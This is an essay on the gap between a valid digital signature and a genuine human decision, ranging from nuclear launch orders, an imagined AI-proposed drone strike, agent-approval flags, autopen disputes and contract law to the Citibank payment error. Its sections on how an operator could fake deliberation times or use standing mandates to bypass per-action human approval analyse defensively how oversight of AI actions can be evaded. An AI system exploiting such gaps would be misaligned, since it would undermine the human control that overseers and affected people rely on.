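# What an Operator's Signature Proves and What Meaningful Human Control Requires

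## Authentic orders and considered decisions: the background

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The launch codes would let him verify that the order came from the president, but they carried no information about how the president had reached the decision.

When a rule reserves a grave or irreversible act for human decision, an organization may record the approval with a digital signature, a value that a computer calculates from some data and a secret key. A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular key signed particular data. But such rules generally require that a person understood the act, weighed it and chose it, which a signature does not establish. In the debate on autonomous weapons, this standard is called meaningful human control, and it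 requires the human's part in an attack to be informed and effective.

### Hering's question

Hering had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War before he entered missile training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The course covered the checks on launch crews in detail. In Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017), he and the presenters explained that the two officers in an underground control center each decode an incoming order, compare results, and must turn their keys at the same moment, so neither can launch alone. Hering was satisfied with these checks. He began to have doubts when the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would fire first, and he noticed that nobody had described any check on the person who would order one.

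Most retellings give Hering's question in its short form. In Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* he puts it to the instructor privately after class. The instructor asked for it in writing, and 44 years later Hering read passages of his letter aloud on Radiolab. They are broader than the short form and do not contain the word "sane". He wrote that he might one day have to launch on "an invalid, unlawful order", and asked how he could be sure he was taking part in a justifiable act. He would turn his key, he wrote, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to take one man's judgment on blind faith. The historian Wellerstein, who helped the program reconstruct the wording, sums up the question in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) as whether the order was legal, considered and sane. Whether it was considered is the hardest of these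 to check, and a sane president can give a lawful order after hardly any thought.

Hering's superiors told him that he had no need to know. The Air Force took him out of training about six days before graduation, withheld his promotion, withdrew his security clearance, and retired him after he had exhausted his appeals. The two sides still disagree about what he had asked for. The head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear command, wrote that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn his key but added a condition each time, such as that he thought the order legal or the launch necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. By his account, he never wanted to judge the president's order himself, only to hear that somebody had a way of checking it. Wellerstein had not seen the Air Force's file when he spoke to the program, so the public evidence does not settle the matter.

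The Air Force had a reason to worry about launch officers who deliberate. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, explained on Radiolab that deterrence works only if an adversary believes the United States will respond, and a crew that might stop to weigh the order weakens that belief. In testimony to the US Senate, the political scientist Feaver (2017) described the same tension as a trade-off between "always" and "never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off without that order. Neither goal concerns the quality of the president's decision. Coded locks on weapons stationed near possible battlefields served the "never" goal, since a thief could not use a locked weapon.

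The arrangement is much the same today. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the president would identify himself to the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly kept on a card he always carries. The Service says neither the military nor Congress could overrule his order. Military personnel have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Some analysts estimate that a president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. A president considering a first strike could have far longer, but nothing requires him to use that time.

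In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described to Congress a "decision conference" that would follow a presidential order. The conference would authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed" about what a launch would mean. Codes can authenticate an order, but whether the president is fully informed depends on what the people in the conference say to each other and whether the president listens.

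Ron Rosenbaum, the journalist who has followed Hering's case since the 1970s, asks in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), "Who authenticates the authenticator?" He imagines a crew wondering whether its order comes from a president off his medication or from a computer worm posing as the president. Better codes would help only against the worm. Wellerstein worries less about madness than about an ill-advised order given on impulse. He trusts that the military would somehow avoid carrying out an obviously deranged command, but doubts that anyone would abort a bad one that arrived in the correct format with the correct codes.

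### Keys, hashes, timestamps and logs

Digital signatures authenticate data roughly as launch codes authenticate orders. The US government's specification is the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each signer has two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays secret and produces signatures. The signer can share the public key with anyone, who can then use it to check signatures without learning the private key.

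Signing usually begins with computing a hash of the data. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing a comma in a long document therefore gives a different hash. The signer's computer combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, another computer recalculates the document's hash and tests it against the signature and the public key.

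RSA is the oldest of the three signature techniques that NIST approves. In a small example, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 33 and 7, and the document's hash is 2. (Real systems also pad the hash, which this example omits.) The signer raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. The checker raises 29 to the power 3, which gives 24,389, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the document so that its hash became 5, the checker would still get 2 from the signature, and the check would fail because the two numbers differ.

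The number 33 is so small that anyone can split it into 3 times 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use a number more than 600 digits long, which nobody can split with present computers, though NIST warns that a large quantum computer could defeat all three techniques.

Mathematics can link a signature to a key, but linking the key to its owner takes a further step. This is usually a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that a given public key belongs to a given owner. NIST observes that without this step, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The owner need not be a person, since NIST's definition of an "entity" that may hold keys and sign also covers organizations, devices and processes.

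A trusted timestamp is evidence that data existed before a certain moment. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a protocol in which a user sends the hash of some data to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service never sees the data and must leave the requester's identity out of the timestamp. The timestamp does not show how long the data had already existed, so a signature timestamped at noon could have been made an hour earlier.

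Tamper-evident logs protect a whole series of records. In a common design, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone later edits or deletes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. The operator could rebuild the chain from that point on, so outsiders keep copies of recent hashes to compare with the log. The log does not protect against an entry that was false when the operator wrote it, or an event that the operator never entered.

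### The officer and the log

Suppose two rival states agree that no uncrewed aircraft may carry out a strike without a human decision. One of them operates such aircraft. An AI system proposes a strike and sets out its case in 1,200 words. An officer opens the proposal at 14:02:19 and signs it at 14:03:07, 48 seconds later. The aircraft strikes. A tamper-evident log records the signature, the hash of the proposal and the two times, much as some treaty proposals would have states record their strikes. Later, a verifier from the rival state receives the log entry, the officer's certificate and the text of the proposal, and has to judge whether the operating state kept the agreement.

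The verifier might want to draw any of these claims from the record:

1. The private key that matches the officer's public key signed this exact proposal.
2. The signing took place at about 14:03.
3. The officer personally used the key.
4. The officer meant to approve the strike.
5. The officer understood the strike: what it would hit, what evidence it rested on and what it would probably cause.
6. The officer weighed it, comparing the reasons for and against it and the alternatives to it.
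7. The officer could have refused, and would have refused a bad proposal.

The log supports each claim less strongly than the one before. The first rests on arithmetic that the verifier can repeat. The second needs a clock the verifier has reason to trust, and the third depends on how the operating state issues and guards its keys. If an officer left a key card in the console, the third claim could be false while the first two stayed true. The remaining four concern the officer's mind and circumstances, and the log's only evidence about these is the 48 seconds between opening and signing.

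The claims are ordered by increasing distance from the signed data, and they do not always build on one another. An officer may intend to approve a strike without understanding what it will do. Another may fully understand the proposal but have no power to refuse it, because a commander has already made the decision and wants a signature.

The seventh claim also combines the ability to refuse an order with the willingness to refuse it, which can be separate, as they were in Hering's case. Any missile officer could physically leave the key unturned. According to the Strategic Air Command chief, Hering was disqualified because of a suspicion that he might do so after receiving an authentic order. The Air Force did its best to ensure that the remaining crews would not.

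A dispute over the officer's strike could be about what the rule requires, what happened at the console, or what the record shows, and people easily confuse the three. The American launch rules require a lawful order from the president but set no test of how carefully the president must think. A crew that authenticates the order has therefore established most of what the rules require, and Hering's objection was chiefly to the rules. The agreement between the two rival states is vaguer. "A human decision" might mean an authorized officer's signature, which the log comes close to proving, or an informed and deliberate choice, which the log mostly leaves unproven. The two governments could sign the agreement with different readings in mind and discover the difference only when they argued over a log entry.

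Very different conduct at the console can leave the same record. One officer might spend an hour studying the target with intelligence staff, open the final proposal to confirm that nothing had changed, and sign. Another might read only the first paragraph and sign because they felt they were taking too long. Both could open the file at 14:02:19 and sign it at 14:03:07, leaving the same hash and a valid signature. On the stricter reading of the agreement, only the first officer complied. An officer may also deliberate carefully at a console that fails to write the entry, leaving the verifier with no evidence that anyone decided anything.

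The verifier must also consider who produced each part of the record. An independent service can timestamp the signature, which shows that the signing happened no later than that time. But the time of opening comes from the console's software, which the operating state wrote and runs. If that state wanted the officer to appear to have taken ten minutes, it could have the software record a false opening time of 13:53:07, and the log would preserve it unchanged.

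## What a valid signature proves about a key, a time and a person

The verifier first wants to know whether the officer's private key signed this exact proposal. The cryptographic guarantee is that without this key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on new data, even after seeing many signed messages.

### What a forger cannot do

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest gave the standard definition of a secure signature scheme in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988). In their definition, an attacker has the public key and can ask its owner to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message the owner never signed, even a meaningless one. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance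 of winning.

The definition allows the attacker this much help because old signatures can be useful to a forger. The small RSA key used earlier has 33 and 3 as its public numbers and 33 and 7 as its private ones. The owner's signature on the hash 2 is 29. If the owner also signs a document whose hash is 3, that signature is 9, because 3 to the power 7 is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. Anyone who has seen both signatures can multiply them to get 261, which leaves a remainder of 30. This is a valid signature on the hash 6, since 30 to the power 3 is 27,000, which leaves a remainder of 6. The owner never signed anything with that hash, and the forger never learned the private key. Because there are only 33 possible hashes, the forger could find a document whose hash is 6 by trying a few dozen.

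Padding defeats this trick in real RSA systems. The signer's computer places the hash inside a much longer number with a fixed structure. The product of two such numbers almost never has that structure, so the check rejects the forgery.

The guarantee covers only new data. Anyone can copy an old approval and present it again, and its signature will still be valid. If the officer had signed only the words "strike approved", that signature could be reused to approve every later strike. The signed data therefore has to identify a single act, for example by a serial number, and the system has to refuse any approval it has already used.

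The guarantee also depends on four assumptions: the algorithm is sound, the code that runs it is correct, nobody else has the private key, and the verifier has the right public key for the name. The second assumption failed with Sony's PlayStation 3. Sony signed the console's software with a sound algorithm that needs a fresh random number for each signature, but it used the same number every time. In 2010 a group of hackers showed that they could calculate Sony's private key from two of those signatures. The last assumption failed at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create certificates for websites including Google's. Browsers that trusted DigiNotar then accepted signatures from a key that Google had never held.

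In the officer's case, the operating state issues the certificates. It could issue a second certificate in the officer's name for a key that a computer holds, and let the computer sign. The signature would still pass all of the verifier's mathematical checks.

### The time of signing

The log records the time of signing as 14:03:07, but that time comes from the console's own clock, which the operating state can set. Signing the clock reading would only prevent later changes to it. To learn when the officer signed, the verifier needs evidence from outside the console, one kind to show the earliest possible time and another to show the latest.

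A trusted timestamp of 14:03:08 on the signature proves that the signature existed by then. If the aircraft struck at 14:10, the verifier can rule out an approval fabricated after the strike, but the officer could still have signed the day before.

Establishing the earlier limit requires an unpredictable challenge, a random number that someone other than the signer chooses. Suppose the treaty's monitoring body sends the console such a number at 14:02:19, and the officer's signature covers both the proposal and the number. Nobody could have calculated that signature before the number existed, so the signing came after 14:02:19. Similarly, if a hostage is photographed holding a newspaper, the photograph is no older than that day's edition, and the postmark on the envelope shows that it is no newer than the mailing. With both the challenge and the timestamp, the verifier knows that the signing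 took place within a 49-second window, whatever the console's clock showed.

The challenge has to be unpredictable and come from outside the operating state. If the monitoring body counted upward, the operating state could prepare signatures for the next thousand values. A challenge of 32 random bytes, a common size, has so many possible values that preparing for even a tiny fraction of them is infeasible. A challenge from the operating state's own server would not convince a rival, because the state could have picked it last week. A public NIST service publishes a new random number every minute, and a console could use the latest one as its challenge. The earlier limit would then be 14:02:00, which is slightly looser, but neither state would need to run a server for the other.

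These limits apply only to the signing. A state that wanted the officer to appear unhurried could request the challenge at 13:53:07, leave the console empty, and seat the officer at 14:02:19. The verifier would see an interval of just over ten minutes, with genuine evidence at both ends. The challenge therefore rules out a signature prepared in advance, but it does not expose a false opening time. Even an accurate reading time is only indirect evidence of thought.

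### From the key to the person

The evidence so far concerns a key. Attributing the signature to a person depends on who could use that key when it was made.

The simplest way for the wrong person to use a key is to copy it. In 2025 malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, in one of five attacks that Ganesan (2026) analyzes in *Agent Authenticator*. The passwords and keys were in ordinary storage, where any program on the machine could read them. Secure hardware, such as a smart card, a USB security key or a protected chip in a phone, prevents copying by creating the private key internally and never releasing it. A computer sends the device data and gets a signature back. The verifier can then ask who had the device and could make it sign, rather than who might have copied the officer's key.

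People can still lend a device or share its PIN, and malicious software on the connected computer can send it something to sign while the officer has it unlocked. The eIDAS regulation, the European Union's 2014 law on electronic identification and signatures, addresses this with a standard of control. An "advanced" electronic signature must identify the signatory and come from a key that the signatory can, "with a high level of confidence", use under "his sole control". The signatory must be a human being. Companies and agencies instead use electronic seals, which must be under their control but not their sole control. A seal on the strike approval would identify the state but not an officer.

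The regulation requires only that the signatory *can* keep the key under sole control. An officer who tells a colleague the PIN still has a key that meets this requirement, and the signature looks the same whichever of them makes it. The regulation also allows a specialized provider to keep the key on its own servers for the signatory, in which case sole control depends on how well the provider checks who is logging in. Inside the EU, supervisors and courts enforce these rules. Between two rival states, the operating state would supervise itself, and the verifier could not tell from the signature how strictly that state enforced the requirement.

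### Presence, verification and consent

A record can also include the device's report of what its user did. The most widely used format for such reports is WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, which replace passwords with key pairs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) approved the third version in August 2026 and released a first draft of the fourth, *Web Authentication Level 4* (2026), in September.

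When a user signs in, the website sends random bytes, called a challenge, to the user's device, which may be a phone or a security key. The device signs them together with some data of its own, including two yes-or-no flags. The user presence flag records whether someone interacted with the device, usually by touching it. The user verification flag records whether the device also checked something such as a PIN or a fingerprint.

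Under the definitions in W3C's *Web Authentication Level 3* (2026), a touch does not distinguish one person from another. Verification is intended to do so, but it does not tell the website who the user is. If a device verifies its user on two occasions, the website can conclude that the same user was there both times, but W3C warns that the same user "might not always be the same natural person". Two people may have enrolled their fingerprints on one device, or may know the same PIN. For the officer's strike, a verification flag would show only that somebody able to unlock the officer's device had unlocked it.

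The flags are also only as reliable as the device that sets them. W3C permits devices made entirely of software running on an ordinary computer, and a dishonest program could set both flags with nobody in the room. One defense is attestation, in which a device can present a signed statement, backed by its manufacturer, about what kind of device it is when the user first registers it. W3C tells websites not to rely on the verification flag the first time a device sets it, because they have no reason yet to trust the device's checks. A website can also learn whether a key is of the type that users can copy between their own devices, as many passkeys are. An organization that wanted one officer to hold one key would refuse such keys.

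No flag records consent. W3C defines user consent as the user agreeing with what they are being asked, which "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". The standard's non-binding introduction describes the signed response as "proving the presence and consent of the user". W3C says the user provides consent by touching the key or entering a PIN, which it calls an authorization gesture, but someone who touches the key without reading the prompt makes the same gesture.

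This shortcut does little harm when someone signs in to a website, because the prompt is a few words long, hard to misunderstand, and usually appears just after the user has clicked a button to log in. The officer's proposal is 1,200 words long and concerns people's lives. A designer who labeled WebAuthn's flags "officer consent" in the strike log would be using W3C's word without the reading and understanding that W3C includes in its meaning.

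### A separate flag for human approval

An act may also carry a person's signature even though the person never saw it. Companies now let AI agents publish software and operate cloud services, and the agents often use their owners' credentials. The services they contact then cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, separates two kinds of permission that could easily be confused in a record of such actions.

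The human owner first signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use and what the agent may do there, sets an expiry date, and names the actions that need fresh approval each time. A separate program, which the agent cannot control, holds the agent's keys and checks every request against the mandate. When the program signs a request, it can set two flags in place of WebAuthn's. The "mb" flag means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the "ha" flag means that a human approved this specific action. For an "ha" action, the program sends a summary to the owner's phone, and the owner's passkey signs a hash of the full details. Those details include a random challenge from the service, so the approval covers a single action, cannot be reused, and must have come after the service issued the challenge.

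Applying the design to the aircraft would expose a possible evasion. An officer could sign a mandate at the start of a shift allowing strikes on certain vehicles in a certain area until 18:00. Every strike that afternoon would trace back to a valid human signature, and the state might claim that a human had decided on them. With separate flags, the log would contain "mb" for each strike and no "ha", and the verifier would know that nobody had approved the strikes individually. The treaty would determine whether the mandate was enough.

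Ganesan describes "ha" as a human approving an action. The data shows only that the approver's passkey signed a hash after a gesture on the device, so the questions about shared PINs and unread prompts still apply. His design excludes approvers who knowingly approve something harmful, and he lists approval fatigue, the tendency to wave through repeated requests, as a limitation. He writes that whether people read such prompts carefully "needs user studies". He has not yet built a full version, so the design has had no users to study.

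### Denying a signature

Engineers often say that digital signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that signers cannot convincingly deny their signatures later. This relies on the forgery guarantee, under which only the private key could have produced the signature. It also requires that only one person had the key, which the mathematics does not establish.

"Non-repudiation" has different legal and technical meanings, as Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli pointed out in *Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment* (2000). Under the common law, the person who relies on a disputed signature generally has to prove that it is genuine. The supposed signer may say that it is a forgery, or may admit signing but argue that fraud or undue influence produced the signature. McCullagh and Caelli argued that the technical definition either shifts the burden of proof to the supposed signer or removes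 the right to deny the signature at all. They thought this unfair to people with ordinary computers, where malicious software could use a key without its owner knowing. The owner would have to prove that this had happened, even without understanding how the computer works.

If a bare denial were enough to defeat a signature, a buyer who regretted a contract could claim that a thief had used the key. The buyer could also publish the key online and then argue that anyone might have signed. Timestamps limit this tactic, since a signature that existed before the leak cannot have come from someone who learned the key through it. Still, some presumption in favor of the signature seems necessary if people are to rely on it. Germany's code of civil procedure takes a middle course. A valid signature of the highest eIDAS grade creates an appearance of authenticity, which the other side can overturn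 only with facts that cast serious doubt on whether the named person made the declaration.

The presumption would help very little with the officer's strike. Non-repudiation protects someone who relies on a signature against a signer who later denies making it. Here the operating state wants the signature to count, and the officer, who answers to that state, will probably confirm having signed. The verifier worries that this confirmation is false, and non-repudiation offers no protection against that. If the strike hit a hospital and the state blamed the officer, the presumption would matter, but it would work against the officer, who has the least access to the evidence because the state runs the console, the log and the office that issues the keys.

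### The president's autopen

Public disputes over the autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen, have raised the question of when a signature can be attributed to a person. Harry Truman is said to have been the first American president to use a modern one. An autopen signature is almost worthless as evidence of who made it, because anyone with access to the machine can produce one. Lawyers advising presidents have therefore had to ask what a signature must show if it doesn't have to show who made it.

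In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that a president who has decided to approve a bill may have an aide put his signature on it. The Constitution requires the president to sign a bill he approves, and the Office argued that lawyers in the 1780s already accepted signatures made by someone else's hand. Its oldest cases are English. In a case from a 1632 report, one of a group of forest officers sealed a document with the agreement of all the others, and the court apparently accepted this as equivalent to each adding his own seal. In 1701 a chief justice held that a person could orally authorize someone else to sign a bill of exchange, with the same effect as signing it himself.

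The Office concluded only that the president, once he had decided to approve the bill, could delegate the act of putting his name on it. It did not suggest that he could delegate the decision. The opinion leaves open how anyone would later establish that he had decided. If he may instruct an aide aloud, as the 1701 case allows, the signature may be the only written record.

A pardon may not even need a signature. James Rosemond, a federal prisoner, said that Donald Trump had commuted his sentence in a phone call, although no document recorded it. In *Rosemond v. Hudgins*, a federal appeals court agreed that the president can grant clemency without putting it in writing and, as Law360 reported, held that the missing document did not settle the case by itself. Judge Agee's opinion (2024) still upheld the dismissal of Rosemond's petition. A law professor's post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy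 (2025) cited the case when President Trump declared his predecessor's pardons invalid because an autopen had signed them. If a pardon needs no signature, a defective signature cannot void it, and the remaining question is whether President Joe Biden made the decision.

In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee issued a staff report on the use of the autopen under Biden. According to the committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), aides exercised presidential authority as Biden's condition declined, misused the autopen and failed to document decisions properly. The staff report found record-keeping so poor that the path from the president to a given document was often "difficult or impossible to establish". It treated every autopen action as void unless evidence showed that Biden had taken it. Fortune (2025) noted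 that the report gave no concrete example of a policy that aides had enacted without his knowledge.

The committee's Democratic staff replied using the same evidence. Fourteen former officials had testified for nearly 60 hours. According to the House Oversight Democrats (2025), none could confirm that anyone had used the autopen for clemency or an executive order without Biden's knowledge or authorization. Jeffrey Zients, Biden's last chief of staff, said the pardon decisions came after "many, many meetings". Biden told the *New York Times* that he "made every single one" of the clemency decisions. The Democrats added that the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, had issued official documents without signing them by hand.

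Both sides agree that a machine made the signatures, so examining them more closely would not settle the dispute. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when other records are thin. Under non-repudiation, a signature is presumed to stand for the named person's act, while the committee presumes the opposite for anything the autopen signed. The committee's argument is weak where it infers from a missing record that no decision was made, since a president may decide aloud in a meeting that nobody writes up. The Democrats' evidence is weak because it comes mostly from Biden and from aides whose own conduct was under investigation, and one would expect them to confirm the decisions whether or not they happened. Minutes written at the time by someone with no stake in the answer would be better evidence than either side has offered.

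The committee has no power to undo executive actions. In November 2025 Trump declared Biden's autopen actions terminated, and the committee's chairman welcomed the move in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions*. A criminal inquiry under Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, led to no charges. In March 2026 a source told CBS News that prosecutors had dropped it because they never found a "legal hook" (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). Pirro replied that she could not comment on "ongoing investigations", and Fox 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) took this to mean that the inquiry was still open. In August the argument moved to how the grants had been prepared. Schemmel's *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal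 vetting* (2026) reported internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct clemency decisions that had bypassed the office that normally reviews them. The emails suggest haste and confusion about what the president had decided, but they are weaker evidence that he had decided nothing.

A perfect record of who operated the machine would not settle the whole dispute. Biden commuted about 1,500 sentences in one grant in December 2024, and Comer objected that "the president himself has to know who he's pardoning". The Democrats pointed to Trump's pardon of more than 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol, after which Trump said that going through individual cases would have been "very, very cumbersome". Both grants are in doubt if a president has to consider each person, but both may stand if choosing a category is enough. In that case, staff have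 to work out who falls within the category, and they can list the wrong person without the president having decided anything about that person.

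## Signing a record and meaning to approve an act

Suppose the verifier accepts that the officer personally used the key at 14:03. This settles attribution, but not whether the officer assented to the strike, which means intending to approve the act that the signed data represents. An officer who touches the key thinking they are logging in again has signed the proposal without assenting to it. A person can also assent without signing personally, as when a president approves a bill and has an aide sign it.

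English judges drew the same distinction two centuries ago. In *Selby v. Selby*, a case collected in *What is a Signature?* (Reed, 2000), a mother ended a letter with "believe me the most affectionate of mothers" and did not add her name. The court held that she had not signed it. The words might identify her, but they did not show that she meant to sign and so commit herself to the contents.

### One act under several descriptions

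It is hard to say what someone meant to do, because any act fits many descriptions. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man moving his arm up and down on a pump handle. With the same movements he is pumping water, refilling the supply of a nearby house, and poisoning the people who live there, because the water is contaminated. He may intend what he does under some of these descriptions and not others. Oedipus meant to strike a man but not to strike his father, though he did both with one blow.

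Anscombe identifies the descriptions under which an act is intentional by asking the person "Why?" In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, a man replies that he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and pumping because he is refilling the house's water supply. An officer asked why he has just signed a record might answer "to destroy the launcher in that building" or "to clear the queue before my shift ends".

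Anscombe also offers a way to test such answers. A person cannot claim to do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first will not bring about the second. An officer who signs in order to destroy a launcher would stop on learning that the building was empty, while one who signs in order to clear the queue could still sign, since the item would leave the queue anyway.

The second officer may still know that the item is a strike. Anscombe considered a pumper in a similar position, who knows about the poison but cares only about his wages, and she denied that he poisons the household intentionally. Few people would excuse him for that reason. For a rule about strikes, knowledge seems a better threshold than purpose. An officer who knows that signing will send an aircraft against this building, and signs, has assented to the strike whatever the motive, though an officer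 who doesn't care about the result has failed to weigh it. An officer who works through forty items without noticing that this one is a strike has not assented to it.

In all these cases the strike is still something the officer did. Donald Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him, held that an action is something a person does that is intentional under some description. In his essay "Agency" (1971), a naval officer torpedoes a ship he takes for the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is his action, although he did not mean to do it. Other philosophers would count several actions here, each generated by the one before, but on either view, whether the officer did it and whether he meant to do it are separate questions. Responsibility may also depend on whether he knew, or should have known, that the troubling description was true, a question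 suggested by God and the Good Life's student guide, *Anscombe’s Intention*.

### What a signature does in law

Courts have long accepted initials, printed names and rubber stamps as signatures. According to Reed, a mark counts as a signature if it provides evidence of who signed, that the person meant it as a signature, and that the person approved and adopted the contents. In practice, judges presume approval from the fact of signing, and a signer who denies having approved the contents has to prove it.

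In the classic English case, *L'Estrange v. F. Graucob, Limited* (1934), Mrs. L'Estrange bought an automatic slot machine that did not work properly. She had signed the sales agreement without reading it, and its small print excluded all warranties. The Divisional Court ruled for the seller. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signature binds the signer, and that it is "wholly immaterial" whether the signer read the document.

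The High Court of Australia applied the same rule to a manager at a medical wholesaler in *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004). He had signed a carrier's form just below a printed request to read the conditions on the back, but did not read them. The carrier then let a consignment of flu vaccine reach the wrong temperature. The conditions excluded the carrier's liability, and the court dismissed a claim worth A$683,061.86. It said that a signature leads a reasonable reader to believe that the signer either has read and approved the contents or "is willing to take the chance of being bound". Either is enough for a contract, but a rule that requires human judgment is met only if the signer read and approved the contents, which the signature does not show.

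Signers have a narrow defence called *non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed". Connell, in *Not My Doctrine?*, explains that it originally protected only blind and illiterate people who had, without being careless, relied on a seriously wrong explanation of a document. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Gallie v Lee* (1970). Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow whose spectacles were broken, signed a document after Lee, her nephew's business associate, told her it gave her house to the nephew. It actually transferred the house to Lee for £3,000, which he never paid. Lee mortgaged the house to a building society for £2,000 and defaulted, and the society sought possession.

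The trial judge believed Gallie and declared the document void. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the House of Lords agreed, in an appeal usually cited as *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*. Lord Wilberforce limited the plea to cases where consent is totally lacking because the transaction differs in substance or kind from the one the signer intended. Lord Reid denied it to anyone who had not taken the trouble to find out the document's general effect. He observed that many people sign whatever a trusted adviser puts in front of them. They cannot use the plea, because it requires a mistaken belief about the document and they never formed any belief about it. An officer who signed a strike without looking at it would be unable to use the plea for the same reason.

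In all three cases the signer had not read the document, and the signer's side lost. The courts decided who should bear a loss without finding that anyone had understood the document.

### Why the legal rule does not carry over

The rule protects people who rely on signatures. The building society lent money on the strength of Gallie's signature and had no way of knowing about her spectacles. If signers could escape their obligations by proving that they had not understood, nobody could safely act on a signed document, and Chief Justice Latham of Australia warned in 1948 of "chaos" in everyday business. The rule also gives people a reason to read before they sign. Latham thought it was the signer's responsibility to refuse until satisfied. People who sign unread contracts are also mostly risking their own money, which they are entitled to do.

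An officer who signs an unread strike proposal risks the lives of people in the building, who never agreed to that risk. Reliance on the signature also matters less here. A commander who releases the aircraft relies on it and may fairly hold the officer to it. But the rival state relied on a promise that a person would decide, and holding the officer responsible afterward does not fulfill that promise.

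The incentive to read carries over in part, since officers who answer for everything they sign have some reason to read it. But the High Court of Australia acknowledged that people often sign legal instruments without reading and understanding all their terms, and they do so even though the rule penalizes them for it. The penalty also comes after the act, when money can usually repair a bad contract but cannot repair a death.

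The two states might sensibly prefer a test they can check, such as a valid signature from an authorized officer, to an endless argument about somebody's state of mind. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart once asked about contracts whether a signature is conclusive evidence of agreement or is itself a criterion of agreement. In contract law it can be a criterion, so that signing counts as agreeing. If the treaty defined "a human decision" in the same way, every signed strike would comply by definition, regardless of the officer's judgment.

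Reed found that British statutes often require an official's signature before the state enters premises, detains a ship or temporarily imprisons a soldier. These signatures are closer to the officer's case than signatures on contracts are, because they authorize harm to someone else. But their function is to validate the use of the power, which is a separate question from whether the official considered the matter properly.

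### Three approvals at Citibank

On August 11, 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that none of them meant to make. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 trial judgment gives the facts, and the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) repeats them almost word for word. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and repayment was not due until 2023. That day the bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest and to move about $894 million of principal into a "wash account", an internal account that would keep the money in the bank.

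In the bank's software, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then redirect the principal. Unless someone overrode the default, Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders.

Citibank required "six-eye" approval, meaning that three people had to review the transaction:

- Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, entered the payment. He directed the field labeled "PRINCIPAL" to the wash account. The bank's manual also required him to fill in two other fields, "FRONT" and "FUND", and he left those unchanged.
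- Arokia Raj, a Wipro team manager, checked the entry. The screen, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes, clearly showed "PRINCIPAL" going to an internal account.
- Vincent Fratta, a Citibank senior manager in Delaware, gave the final approval by email. He told Raj to proceed and added, "Principal is going to wash."

Judge Furman found that all three believed the one field was enough. When Raj released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to continue. The warning gave no amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, he probably took the warning as confirmation that everything was in order, and he clicked yes.

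All three intended to approve this entry and to pay interest while keeping the principal in the bank. None intended to repay Revlon's loan three years early, though that is what they did. The bank's procedure did not use digital signatures, but adding them would not have helped, because the log would have contained three valid signatures on the same instructions that Flexcube carried out.

Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), while others refused to return their share, which came to more than $500 million. Judge Furman let them keep it under a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives money it is owed without notice that the payment was a mistake. He found that these lenders had sincerely believed the payment was deliberate, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suppose that such a sophisticated bank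 had made so large a mistake. They inferred the bank's intent from its competence, and the operating state would like the verifier to draw a similar inference from its approval procedure.

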